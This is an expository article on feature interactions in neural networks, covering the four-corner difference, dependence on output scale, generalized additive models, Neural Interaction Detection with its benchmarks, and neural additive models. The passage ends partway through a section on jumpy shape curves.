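# Limiting feature interactions in neural networks: additive architectures and how interactions are measured

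## What a feature interaction is and what an additive model leaves out

A neural network computes a prediction from input variables, or features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the words of a sentence. In most networks, the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the values of the others. For example, being ten years older may raise the predicted risk of death a lot for a patient with high blood pressure but hardly at all for one without it. Statisticians call this an interaction. Interactions help make neural networks accurate, but they also make them hard to interpret, because the effect of age on the prediction can't be stated without fixing the patient's other features. Some researchers therefore design networks that can form no interactions, or only a few chosen ones, while others leave the network unrestricted and try to measure the interactions it has learned.

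A standard neural network consists of layers of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the top layer's values, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the data. In a dense network, each unit can take input from every unit in the layer below. Without activation functions, the whole network would reduce to a weighted sum of the features, and no features would interact. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, therefore trace interactions to the hidden units, where the activation function applies a nonlinear transformation to a sum of several features.

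### Interactions and their order

The definition that Tsang and colleagues apply to networks comes from work on regression trees. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) defines two features x₁ and x₂ as interacting in a function F unless F can be written as a sum of two functions, one that does not depend on x₁ and one that does not depend on x₂. For example, in sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃, x₁ interacts with both x₂ and x₃, but x₂ and x₃ do not interact, because the sine term does not depend on x₃ and the product does not depend on x₂. Under this definition, interactions need not be products, the form that older statistical methods usually assumed.

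The same idea extends to larger groups. A set of d features has an interaction of order d if F cannot be written as a sum of functions that each ignore at least one member of the set, so a pairwise interaction has order 2. Tsang and colleagues give the example x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which contains a pairwise interaction between x₁ and x₂ and an interaction of order 3 among x₂, x₃ and x₄.

An interaction of order d can exist only if every smaller group of two or more of its features also interacts. If x₁ and x₂ do not interact, F is a sum of a part without x₁ and a part without x₂, so no larger set containing both can interact either. The converse is false. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, all three pairs interact, but the triple does not, because each term leaves out one of the three features. An analyst therefore needs to test a triple only when all three of its pairs interact, which saves a great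 deal of searching. High-order interactions do occur, though. Sorokina and colleagues examined a simulated robot arm with eight joints and found that six of the joint angles formed a single interaction of order 6, while the other two interacted with nothing. They first tested all 20 triples, 15 quadruples and 6 quintuples of those six angles, and every one interacted.

A feature's main effect is the part of the output that depends on that feature alone. An additive model is the sum of a constant and main effects, so it leaves out exactly the interactions, which are the terms of order 2 or above. When a function has interactions, how it is divided between interactions and main effects is partly a matter of convention. For example, (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) can be treated as a single interaction term or expanded to x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂ + 1, which also has a main effect for each feature.

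Interaction and correlation are different properties, although some authors use "interaction" for both. Two correlated features can still contribute separately to the output, and two statistically independent features can interact strongly. Sorokina and colleagues discovered an interaction between location and year in sightings of house finches in the north-eastern United States. The effect of location on the number of birds changed from year to year, which one would not normally expect. An eye disease had been spreading slowly through the region during the decade that the records covered. A model that added separate curves for year, latitude and longitude could not have represented this interaction.

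### The four-corner difference

A simple calculation tests for a pairwise interaction. Take two values of each feature, a and a′ for the first, b and b′ for the second, evaluate the function at the four combinations, and compute

f(a,b) − f(a′,b) − f(a,b′) + f(a′,b′).

This four-corner difference is the effect of changing the first feature when the second is b, minus the effect of the same change when the second is b′. The table compares an additive function with a product.

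| | 3x₁ + 2x₂, at x₂ = 0 | 3x₁ + 2x₂, at x₂ = 1 | x₁x₂, at x₂ = 0 | x₁x₂, at x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

For the additive function, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 3 in either column, and the four-corner difference is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0. For the product, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 0 in one column and 1 in the other, so the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In general, the four-corner difference for the product is (a − a′)(b − b′), which is nonzero whenever a ≠ a′ and b ≠ b′.

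A function of two features is additive exactly when this quantity is zero for every choice of the four values. If the function is a sum g(x₁) + h(x₂), the quantity is zero because each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Conversely, if the quantity is always zero, then fixing a′ and b′ as reference values gives f(a,b) = f(a,b′) + f(a′,b) − f(a′,b′), which is a function of a plus a function of b plus a constant. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, proves the statement for any number of features by exchanging one feature at a time between two inputs and treating all the remaining features as the second argument. The proof requires every combination of feature values to be a possible input. Real data often lack some combinations, and then a zero quantity on the observed points does not determine how the function behaves elsewhere.

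A four-corner difference of zero at one set of values does not prove that two features don't interact. For example, x₁ and x₂ interact in the function x₁²x₂, but the difference is zero when x₁ moves between −1 and 1 because x₁² is the same at both ends. If a function has other features, the analyst holds them fixed while changing the two being tested. The two features have no interaction only if the difference is zero for all of their values, wherever the other features are fixed.

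Epidemiologists have long used the same quantity for pairs of risk factors and call it the interaction contrast, as does *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*.

### Interaction depends on the scale of the output

Whether two features interact can depend on the scale used for the output. A non-linear change of scale can create or remove an interaction, but a change of units, such as from centimetres to inches, cannot, because it only multiplies the four-corner difference by a constant. Classifiers usually compute log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome, and then convert them into a probability. Suppose the log-odds of a disease are −4 when neither of two risk factors is present, and each factor adds 2.

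| | Log-odds, B absent | Log-odds, B present | Probability, B absent | Probability, B present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A absent | −4 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| A present | −2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.500 |

On the log-odds scale the four-corner difference is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. On the probability scale it is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018, or about 0.28. The curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is nearly flat where the probability is near zero and steep where it is around one half, so the same step of 2 in log-odds adds 0.10 to a probability of 0.018 and 0.38 to a probability of 0.119. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls this kind of interaction "mechanical", to separate it from one that the modeller put into the underlying score.

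Measuring interaction with ratios changes the result again for these four numbers. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes three measures of interaction between two treatments: the four-corner difference of the response rates, a ratio of risk ratios and a ratio of odds ratios. For the numbers in the table, the difference is positive. The ratio of risk ratios is about 0.63, which is a negative interaction because it is below the neutral value of 1. The ratio of odds ratios is exactly 1, which means there is no interaction on that measure.

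A logarithm can remove an interaction, since log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂ for positive values. If x₁ is 1 or 2 and x₂ is 1 or 3, the products 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a four-corner difference of 2, while their logarithms have a difference of zero. This matters in genetics. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, studied height in about 300,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health database. A score that sums many genetic variants appeared to act differently in men and women, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹. After they took the logarithm of height, the p-value was 0.09. A variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to taller people, and so adds more to men on average. Across 32 traits, 23% of the significant interactions between genetic scores and sex disappeared under a logarithm, and 46% under some power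 transformation.

Other interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves order. In an additive function, a given change in one feature always moves the output in the same direction. If the same change raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, as in the logical "exclusive or", no such rescaling can make the function additive. The genetic effects on testosterone in the same study came close to this pattern, and their interaction with sex remained significant on nearly every scale that Costantino and colleagues tried.

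So a claim that a model has no interactions is incomplete without a scale. For networks, the usual scale is the one on which the model adds its terms, before the final conversion, and *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) defines interactions there. This scale is convenient and suits the study of how a model computes. A doctor who cares how many extra patients will fall ill has reason to prefer probabilities, and Kenneth Rothman and other epidemiologists have argued for judging risk factors on that scale.

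### Generalized additive models

Additive models are older than their neural versions. In linear regression each feature contributes a fixed multiple of its value, so its effect is a straight line. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each line with a smooth curve of any shape that the data support:

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a constant, and each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that takes one feature and returns that feature's contribution. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. For a numerical outcome such as a price, g may leave the expected outcome unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the log-odds because, as Hastie and Tibshirani explain, a sum of curves can take any value, including values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability.

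The main motive for leaving out interactions was a shortage of data. One can estimate a curve in one feature by averaging the outcomes of cases with similar values. With many features, hardly any cases are similar in all of them, so the average has to include distant cases and becomes badly biased. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. An additive model avoids it by smoothing along one feature at a time. The fitting procedure, backfitting, starts with every curve at zero. For each feature in turn, it subtracts the constant and the other features' curves from the outcome, smooths what remains against that feature, and keeps the result as the feature's new curve. It repeats this cycle until the error stops falling.

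Hastie and Tibshirani tried the method on 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The model predicted five-year survival from the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of affected lymph nodes. Replacing straight lines with curves reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 328.8 to 308.2. A formula that other statisticians had built by hand, which included the product of age and year, reached 302.3. The automatically fitted curves therefore achieved most of the hand-built formula's improvement without any interaction.

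People want such models today mainly because they can read them. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) use a separate neural network for each shape function. They stress that the plotted curves are an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. An explanation fitted to a dense network afterwards only approximates the network. To check a prediction by hand, a reader takes the value from each curve, adds these values to the constant and applies the link. A reader can also spot a curve that makes no sense. Di Cecco recalls a well-known additive model of pneumonia patients in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, an artifact of how hospitals triaged asthmatic patients. The same pattern could easily have gone unnoticed in a dense network.

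This exactness applies only to the sum before the link, so a curve on the log-odds scale does not give a fixed change in probability. The curves also describe the model's arithmetic, not the causes of the outcome. Hastie and Tibshirani noted that when features depend on one another, different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. For example, if two features always have equal values, the whole effect can appear in either feature's curve. Once a modeller adds a term for a pair of features, neither feature's curve shows its entire contribution, as Van Ness and Udell (2025) point out in *dnamite* about their own software for neural additive models.

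### The California Housing data

Many experiments on additive networks use the same table of house prices from the 1990 United States census. The common version, described in Inria's teaching notebook *The California housing dataset*, has 20,640 rows, one for each census block group, a district of typically 600 to 3,000 people. The eight features are median income, median house age, average numbers of rooms, bedrooms and occupants per household, population, latitude and longitude. The target is the median house value in units of $100,000, with values above 5 recorded as 5. Some copies lack a few bedroom counts, and Di Cecco drops those rows, leaving 20,433. The averages include extreme values, partly because holiday resorts have many houses and few households. Three quarters of the districts have fewer than 3.3 occupants per household, but the largest entry is 1,243.

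The best-known interaction in the data is between latitude and longitude. Sorokina and colleagues trained one ensemble of regression trees that could combine the two and another that could not, and the second predicted clearly worse on held-out districts. Expensive houses cluster along the coast and around the big cities, and the Californian coast runs diagonally, so both coordinates are needed to work out how near the sea a district is. The additive model of Agarwal and colleagues learned a longitude curve with sharp jumps around San Francisco and Los Angeles. Redding, an inland town some 300 kilometres north of San Francisco, has almost the same longitude as that city, so it receives almost the same contribution from the curve. Only the latitude curve can correct for this, but it then lowers the prediction by the same amount everywhere else at Redding's latitude, including on the coast.

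## How a ReLU unit creates an interaction, and how to read it from the weights

A dense network can learn that the effect of longitude on house prices depends on latitude, because its hidden units add features and then apply a nonlinear function to the sum. A single ReLU unit with two inputs shows how this works. The graph of the ReLU is two straight lines that meet in a kink at zero.

### One unit with two inputs

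Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1. The table gives three functions of them, with the four-corner difference in the last row.

| x₁, x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Four-corner difference | 0 | 1 | −2 |

In the first function, the sum x₁ + x₂ never falls below zero, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the features do not interact. In the second, subtracting 1 turns the four sums into −1, 0, 0 and 1. The ReLU's kink at zero lies inside this range, and the ReLU replaces −1 with 0. The result is 1 only when both features are 1, so the unit computes the logical AND, which for these inputs equals the product x₁x₂. The third function subtracts this unit twice from the plain sum and so computes the exclusive or (XOR), which no additive model can represent.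 A network needs only two hidden units to compute XOR, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equals the plain sum.

The first two functions have the same weights and differ only in the constant, which sets where the kink falls relative to the data. Widening the range of the data can have the same effect as changing the constant. If x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) gives 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the unit that previously showed no interaction has a four-corner difference of 2.

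For any weights, let p be the shift in the unit's weighted sum when the first feature changes, and q the shift when the second changes. If the sums at all four corners lie on the same side of zero, the ReLU acts as a straight line and the four-corner difference is zero. If the lowest sum is negative and the highest is positive, the features interact, and the size of the difference is the smallest of four numbers: |p|, |q|, the distance from the lowest sum to zero, and the distance from zero to the highest sum. A unit with weights of 10 and 0.1 on two features that range from 0 to 1 can therefore produce a difference of at most 0.1, the smaller weight. The main method for reading interactions from weights relies on this limit.

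### Why second derivatives miss the interaction

For a smooth function, the usual test for interaction is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which measures how the slope in x₁ changes as x₂ changes. It is the limit of the four-corner difference divided by the rectangle's area as the rectangle shrinks to a point. In a ReLU unit with weights w₁ and w₂, the slope in x₁ is w₁ on one side of the kink and 0 on the other, so the mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the kink, where it does not exist. A deeper ReLU network has many more kinks but is still linear between them. Computing mixed derivatives at every data point would therefore almost surely give only zeros, even in a network with many interactions.

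According to Di Cecco, the interactions of such networks lie in the jumps of the gradient, so a useful measure has to compare points some distance apart. The four-corner difference does this using four evaluations of the network, and it can detect a kink anywhere inside the rectangle. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) applies it to whole networks by replacing one feature, then the other, then both with reference values, and averaging the absolute difference over many pairs of inputs and references. A later section covers scores of this kind, which use only a network's outputs.

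Several kinks together can imitate a smooth interaction. The product of two features is a difference of two squares:

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

Each square depends on a single sum or difference, and n ReLU units with evenly spaced kinks can approximate it with n straight segments. If x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, the 2n units together approximate the product with an error of at most 1/n². Twenty units in one hidden layer are therefore enough to keep the error within 0.01, and doubling the number of units cuts the error to a quarter.

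### Where features have to meet

Tsang and colleagues prove that if a set of features interacts in a larger network, at least one hidden unit depends on all of them, either directly or through the layers below. In the graph of the network's nonzero weights, that unit is a common descendant of the features. The final output does not count as a common descendant here, because it only adds up the top hidden layer.

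The proof assumes the opposite, that no hidden unit depends on the whole set. Each top-layer unit then doesn't depend on at least one of the set's features, so the units can be grouped by a feature they don't depend on. The first group contains the units that don't depend on the first feature, the second contains the remaining units that don't depend on the second, and so on. The output is a constant plus the weighted sums of these groups, and each sum leaves out one feature of the set, so by definition the set does not interact. For example, three units that depend on x₁ and x₂, on x₂ and x₃, and on x₁ and x₃ can create three pairwise interactions but not an interaction of order 3.

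Adding the outputs of separate paths at the end therefore creates no interaction between them, but applying a nonlinearity to the sum can. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is additive. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and another layer subtracts 1 from this sum and applies a ReLU, the output is their logical "and", even though no unit in the first layer depends on both features. A link function also comes after the final sum, but by convention it is not counted as creating an interaction.

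The converse of the proposition usually holds, but not always. Later layers can cancel an interaction that an earlier layer created, as Tsang and colleagues show with two units:

ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) − ReLU(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Both features feed into both units, but the output is a weighted sum of the features. Exact cancellation requires the two units' weights to match perfectly, which is very unlikely after training on noisy data. A more common exception is a unit whose inputs all fall on one side of its kink, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) when each feature is 0 or 1.

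In a trained dense network, nearly all weights are nonzero, so every pair of features shares descendants. The proposition then rules out no interactions, and it is more useful to measure how strong each possible interaction is.

### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang and colleagues built Neural Interaction Detection (NID), a method for detecting interactions from a network's weights. They first train a dense network with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes unneeded connections towards zero. Then they rank possible interactions without running more data through the network. The following small network has four features, three units (A, B and C) in the first hidden layer, and two (D and E) in the second. Its output is 2D − E plus a constant.

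| First-layer unit | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ | Weight on x₄ | Weight into D | Weight into E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

NID starts by estimating how much each first-layer unit matters for the output. It follows every path from the unit to the output, multiplies the absolute weights along the path, and adds up the paths. Unit A reaches the output through D with 0.5 × 2 = 1 and through E with 1 × 1 = 1, so its aggregated weight is 2. The same calculation gives 2 for B and 1 for C. In a network with L hidden layers, a chain of matrix products does this for all units at once:

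z = |wʸ|ᵀ |W⁽ᴸ⁾| ⋯ |W⁽²⁾|,

where W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights into layer l and wʸ the weights into the output. Because a ReLU's slope never exceeds 1, raising a unit's value by 1 can change the output by at most its aggregated weight. The true effect may be much smaller. When D and E are both active, A's two paths contribute +1 and −1 and cancel completely.

Next, NID calculates the strength of each set of features at each unit by multiplying the unit's aggregated weight by the smallest absolute weight among those features at that unit. At unit C, which has an aggregated weight of 1, x₁ has a weight of 0.5 and x₄ has a weight of 4, so their strength is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Using the average of the two weights instead would give 2.25. It would also give x₂ and x₄ a strength of 2, although x₂ has no connection to C.

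Tsang and colleagues compared six ways of averaging the weights, from the maximum to the minimum, and the minimum ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one. To support the minimum, they also approximate a single unit ReLU(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂), for inputs between −1 and 1, by the best-fitting quadratic function. The coefficient on x₁x₂ is the smaller of |α₁| and |α₂| times a factor that stays between 0.6 and 0.75. This agrees with the result that a single unit's four-corner difference is at most the smaller shift. In a network with one hidden layer and features between 0 and 1, the sum of a pair's strengths over all units is an upper limit on its four-corner difference. But NID's score leaves out the constants inside the units, so it is the same for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

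To rank sets of every size, NID sorts the features at each unit by absolute weight and scores only the top two, the top three, and so on. At A, the top pair is {x₁, x₂} with strength 2 × 2 = 4, and the top triple is {x₁, x₂, x₃} with strength 2 × 1.5 = 3. At B, the top pair is {x₂, x₃} with strength 4, and the top triple is again {x₁, x₂, x₃} with strength 3. C contributes {x₁, x₄} with strength 0.5, and every other candidate scores zero. Adding each set's strengths over the units gives the following ranking.

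| Candidate | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| x₁, x₂ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| x₂, x₃ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x₁, x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At any single unit, a triple cannot score higher than any pair inside it, because adding a feature cannot raise the minimum. The triple ranks first here because the greedy ranking selects it at both A and B but selects a different pair at each. NID then drops {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} as redundant, since the triple already implies them. An analyst who wants only pairs can instead sum each pair's strength across all units. This gives 7 for {x₁, x₂}, 7 for {x₂, x₃} and 6 for {x₁, x₃}, a pair the greedy ranking never selected.

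*Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) reports that the greedy search needs only O(hd) tests for h first-layer units and d features. With 140 units and 30 features, NID tests 4,060 of the more than one billion possible sets.

To find where the true interactions end in the ranking, Tsang and colleagues train an additive model with a small network for each feature and another for each of the K highest-ranked interactions. They raise K until the model predicts held-out data as well as the network that supplied the ranking. On the California Housing data, the interaction between latitude and longitude ranked first, and a median of two interactions closed 99% of the gap between the purely additive model and the original network. Predicting hourly bicycle rentals took 12 interactions, with an average order of 4.7. On a task that separates the letters A–M from N–Z by 16 measurements of their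 shape, NID returned one interaction of all 16 features. A model with that term predicts well, but it is a dense network again, so the ranking explains very little.

### Ten functions with known interactions

The true interactions in real data are unknown, so Tsang and colleagues also tested NID on ten formulas of ten features each. The formulas mix products, roots, exponentials and trigonometric terms, with interactions of several orders. For each formula, they generated 30,000 examples and trained networks with four hidden layers. They evaluated the pair scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

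The NID paper uses a plain dense network and a second network that adds a small sub-network for each feature, whose output joins the dense part's only in the final sum. The sub-networks are meant to absorb main effects. Without them, a dense unit may carry the main effects of two features at once, and NID can wrongly score the two large weights as an interaction.

| Method | Average of ten | F₂ | F₅ | F₆ | F₇ |
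|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way ANOVA | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| NID, dense network | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| NID, with sub-networks | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

ANOVA and the hierarchical lasso assume quadratic models and perform poorly on interactions with other shapes. Additive Groves, a tree method from Sorokina and colleagues, does not make this assumption. NID's lead over it comes almost entirely from F₅ and F₆. On the other eight functions, Additive Groves and NID with sub-networks both average 0.93, and NID on the plain dense network averages 0.91. NID has a much clearer advantage in speed, running orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves, which has to fit models for each candidate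 interaction.

The extra sub-networks can also make interactions harder to detect, as they did on F₆. This function contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), in which all three features interact. When one of them is near −1 or 1, the root is close to a constant plus ½x₈² + ½x₉² + ½x₁₀², a sum of three separate parabolas. Tsang and colleagues plotted the sub-networks for these features and found these parabolas. The sub-networks had absorbed most of the interaction as main effects, so little of it remained in the dense part for NID to detect, and the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.70. On F₂ and F₄, which contain real main effects, the sub-networks raised the AUC, from 0.79 to 0.85 on F₂ and from 0.85 to almost 1 on F₄.

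NID also worked well with many features, reaching an AUC of 0.98 on simulated data with 1,000 features, 10,000 examples and 950 interacting pairs. It did much worse in a comparison with Shooter, a method that looks specifically for products of features. The simulated data in that comparison contained products of two to five features, and a product could appear without all of the smaller products inside it. Shooter recovered at least 96% of the interactions at each order, while NID recovered between 19% and 30%. NID is poorly suited to such data because its candidates at each unit are always nested, with each pair inside a triple and each triple inside a set of four. Shooter's advantage depends on knowing in advance that the interactions are products.

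### What the weights of the first layer leave out

NID scores only units in the first hidden layer. If x₁ and x₂ enter separate units there and meet one layer higher, as in ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1), NID misses the interaction and gives the pair a score of zero. Trained networks seem to do this less often than one might expect. In *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, Tsang (2020) describes a network trained on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ that mostly kept the two products apart in the first layer and mixed them in the second (see the section on disjoint blocks). A method that searched the second layer for common descendants could therefore report false interactions, such as one between x₁ and x₃.

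Functions such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contain only pairwise interactions, cause a different error. Tsang and colleagues found that NID often reports one interaction of order 3 instead. They could not say whether the ranking or the network itself was to blame. A short calculation shows how a network could produce this result while computing the function correctly:

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ = ½[(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃²].

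A group of ReLU units that each give all three features the same weight can approximate the first square. The units' order-3 interactions cancel when the network adds them up. But NID scores interactions at each unit separately, before they cancel, so it scores the triple as high as any pair.

Correlated features also cause problems for NID, as they do for other detection methods. When two features carry nearly the same information, a network can use either, so the method may attribute an interaction to the wrong features or miss it. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* recommends removing correlated features first or, to study an existing model, generating the inputs by independent random sampling.

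### Later tests of the method

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, repeated the test on the ten functions. Their method, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), deletes all the connections in a network and then restores them from strongest to weakest. It measures how long a group of features stays connected to the output before another feature joins the group. On the same trained networks, NID averaged an AUC of 0.951 and PID 0.957, a difference well within the reported spread. PID uses the connections of the whole network, so its small gain suggests that the later layers added little on these functions. Both methods were robust to changes in architecture but sensitive to the strength of the weight penalty. The type of penalty appears to matter less, since Tsang and colleagues had tried six types and obtained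 average AUCs between 0.93 and 0.95.

*Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data* (Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues, 2025) independently compared NID with methods based on lasso regression, logical rules and random forests. It used simulated short chains of amino acids, with planted combinations that made a chain bind to its target. With 1,000 sequences, most of the methods ranked a planted pair first in more than 80 of 100 data sets. NID was by far the fastest, and one of only two methods that could process 100,000 sequences in less than 100 hours. The other could detect only pairs. When the planted combination was a triple, the methods often ranked one of its pairs first, and the tree-based methods ranked the full triple first more often than NID did. Ranking a pair above the full triple is the opposite of the error on x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, so an analyst should treat the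 interaction order that NID reports as less reliable than the features it names.

*Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks* (van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues, 2025) adapts NID to networks whose connections follow known biology. Each gene has its own unit, which takes input only from genetic variants assigned to that gene. The adapted score multiplies the gene unit's importance by the smaller of two variants' weights. The researchers applied it and other detection methods to data on inflammatory bowel disease from 66,280 people. The methods largely agreed on the candidate pairs, and seven pairs passed a follow-up statistical test.

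NID has no such test of its own. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022), which uses NID to improve insurance models, points out that the scores have no fixed scale, so they can't be compared between networks. NID also has no threshold for separating real interactions from noise, and its scores don't describe an interaction's shape. The cutoff model of Tsang and colleagues partly makes up for the missing threshold, but it selects interactions by their contribution to prediction and gives no error rate.

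Chen, Noble and Lu (2023), in *DeepROCK*, tried to limit the share of reported interactions that are false. They gave the network a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the outcome. Any interaction that involves a knockoff must be false, so the number of high-scoring knockoff pairs indicates how many of the other high-scoring pairs are false. They used the same ten functions, with 20 irrelevant features added, and aimed for at most 20% false interactions among those reported.

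One of their scores followed NID but multiplied the incoming weights instead of taking the smaller one. It ranked the pairs well, but the share of false discoveries exceeded the target. Chen and colleagues suspect that two features with strong main effects receive a high pair score even when they do not interact. Knockoffs have no main effects, so their pairs score too low for a fair comparison. Dividing each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two features' individual importance brought the share of false discoveries below the target. The same researchers and another co-author later introduced Diamond in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Diamond also works with many models other than neural networks, according to UW–Madison College of Engineering's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover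 disease leading biomarker interactions*.

DeepROCK's results on real data show how hard such findings are to check. In a study of gene regulation in fruit fly embryos, its weight-based version reported 17 interactions between proteins that bind to DNA, at a target false discovery rate of 10%. Nine were on a list of well-established interactions, and three more were in a database of experimentally verified ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the other five to shared partners. For example, Snail and Zelda both interact with a third protein, Twist, which may have raised their joint score even if they don't interact directly.

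## Neural additive models: one sub-network for each feature

A designer can prevent feature interactions by leaving out the connections that would create them, rather than searching for interactions in a trained network. The neural additive model (NAM) of Agarwal and colleagues has a separate small network for each feature and combines the outputs of these sub-networks only in a final sum. No hidden unit depends on more than one feature, so features cannot interact on the scale of that sum.

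### From the features to the prediction

A NAM for the California house prices has eight sub-networks. Each takes only one feature, such as median income or latitude, and returns a single number. The model adds the eight numbers to a constant to predict the price. For a yes-or-no outcome, it would then apply the link. A typical sub-network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, which gives it 6,401 adjustable numbers, compared with one per feature in a linear model.

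A NAM is also a dense network with most of its weights held at zero. With three features, and with the hidden units sorted by feature, the weights between two hidden layers form this matrix:

| | From x₁'s units | From x₂'s units | From x₃'s units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into x₁'s units | W₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Into x₂'s units | 0 | W₂ | 0 |
| Into x₃'s units | 0 | 0 | W₃ |

Such a matrix is block-diagonal. With eight features and 64 units per feature in each hidden layer, a dense matrix between the first two hidden layers would have 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. The NAM uses 8 × 64 × 64 = 32,768 of them, or one eighth.

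The sub-networks train together by gradient descent, whereas backfitting updates one curve at a time. They all receive the same error signal, so each adjusts to what the others currently leave unexplained. The prediction depends only on the sum of the curves and a constant, so raising one curve by 5 and lowering another by 5 leaves it unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, Agarwal and colleagues subtract from each curve its mean over the training data and adjust the constant to match. A positive value on a curve then raises the prediction relative to that feature's average contribution, and a negative value lowers it.

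Two of the regularizers used to train neural additive models are specific to additive models. The output penalty adds the average squared output of the sub-networks to the training loss, which keeps each curve near zero unless the data support a larger effect. Feature dropout switches off whole sub-networks at random during training, so the model can't rely on just one of several correlated features and spreads the contribution across them.

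For their accuracy tests, Agarwal and colleagues combined 20 NAMs, each trained on a different random split of the training data. An average of additive models is still additive if their outputs are averaged before the link function is applied. For their plots, they overlaid the curves of up to 100 NAMs as thin lines to show where the models disagree.

William Potts described a forerunner of this architecture, the generalized additive neural network, in 1999. It also gave each feature its own sub-network, but with a single hidden layer of one to five units. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Potts's method did not use backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network. An analyst had to inspect plots of the remaining errors, add or remove hidden units by hand, and fit the model again. This was so laborious that most features ended up with one hidden unit.

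### Jumpy curves and ExU units

Some real effects are abrupt. In MIMIC-II, a database of intensive-care patients, the NAM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure drops just above 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively beyond these thresholds. Another curve, for a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood, drops at exactly 332. Most patients had no such measurement, often because they seemed healthy in this respect and doctors skipped the test, so the data contained the average, 332, instead.

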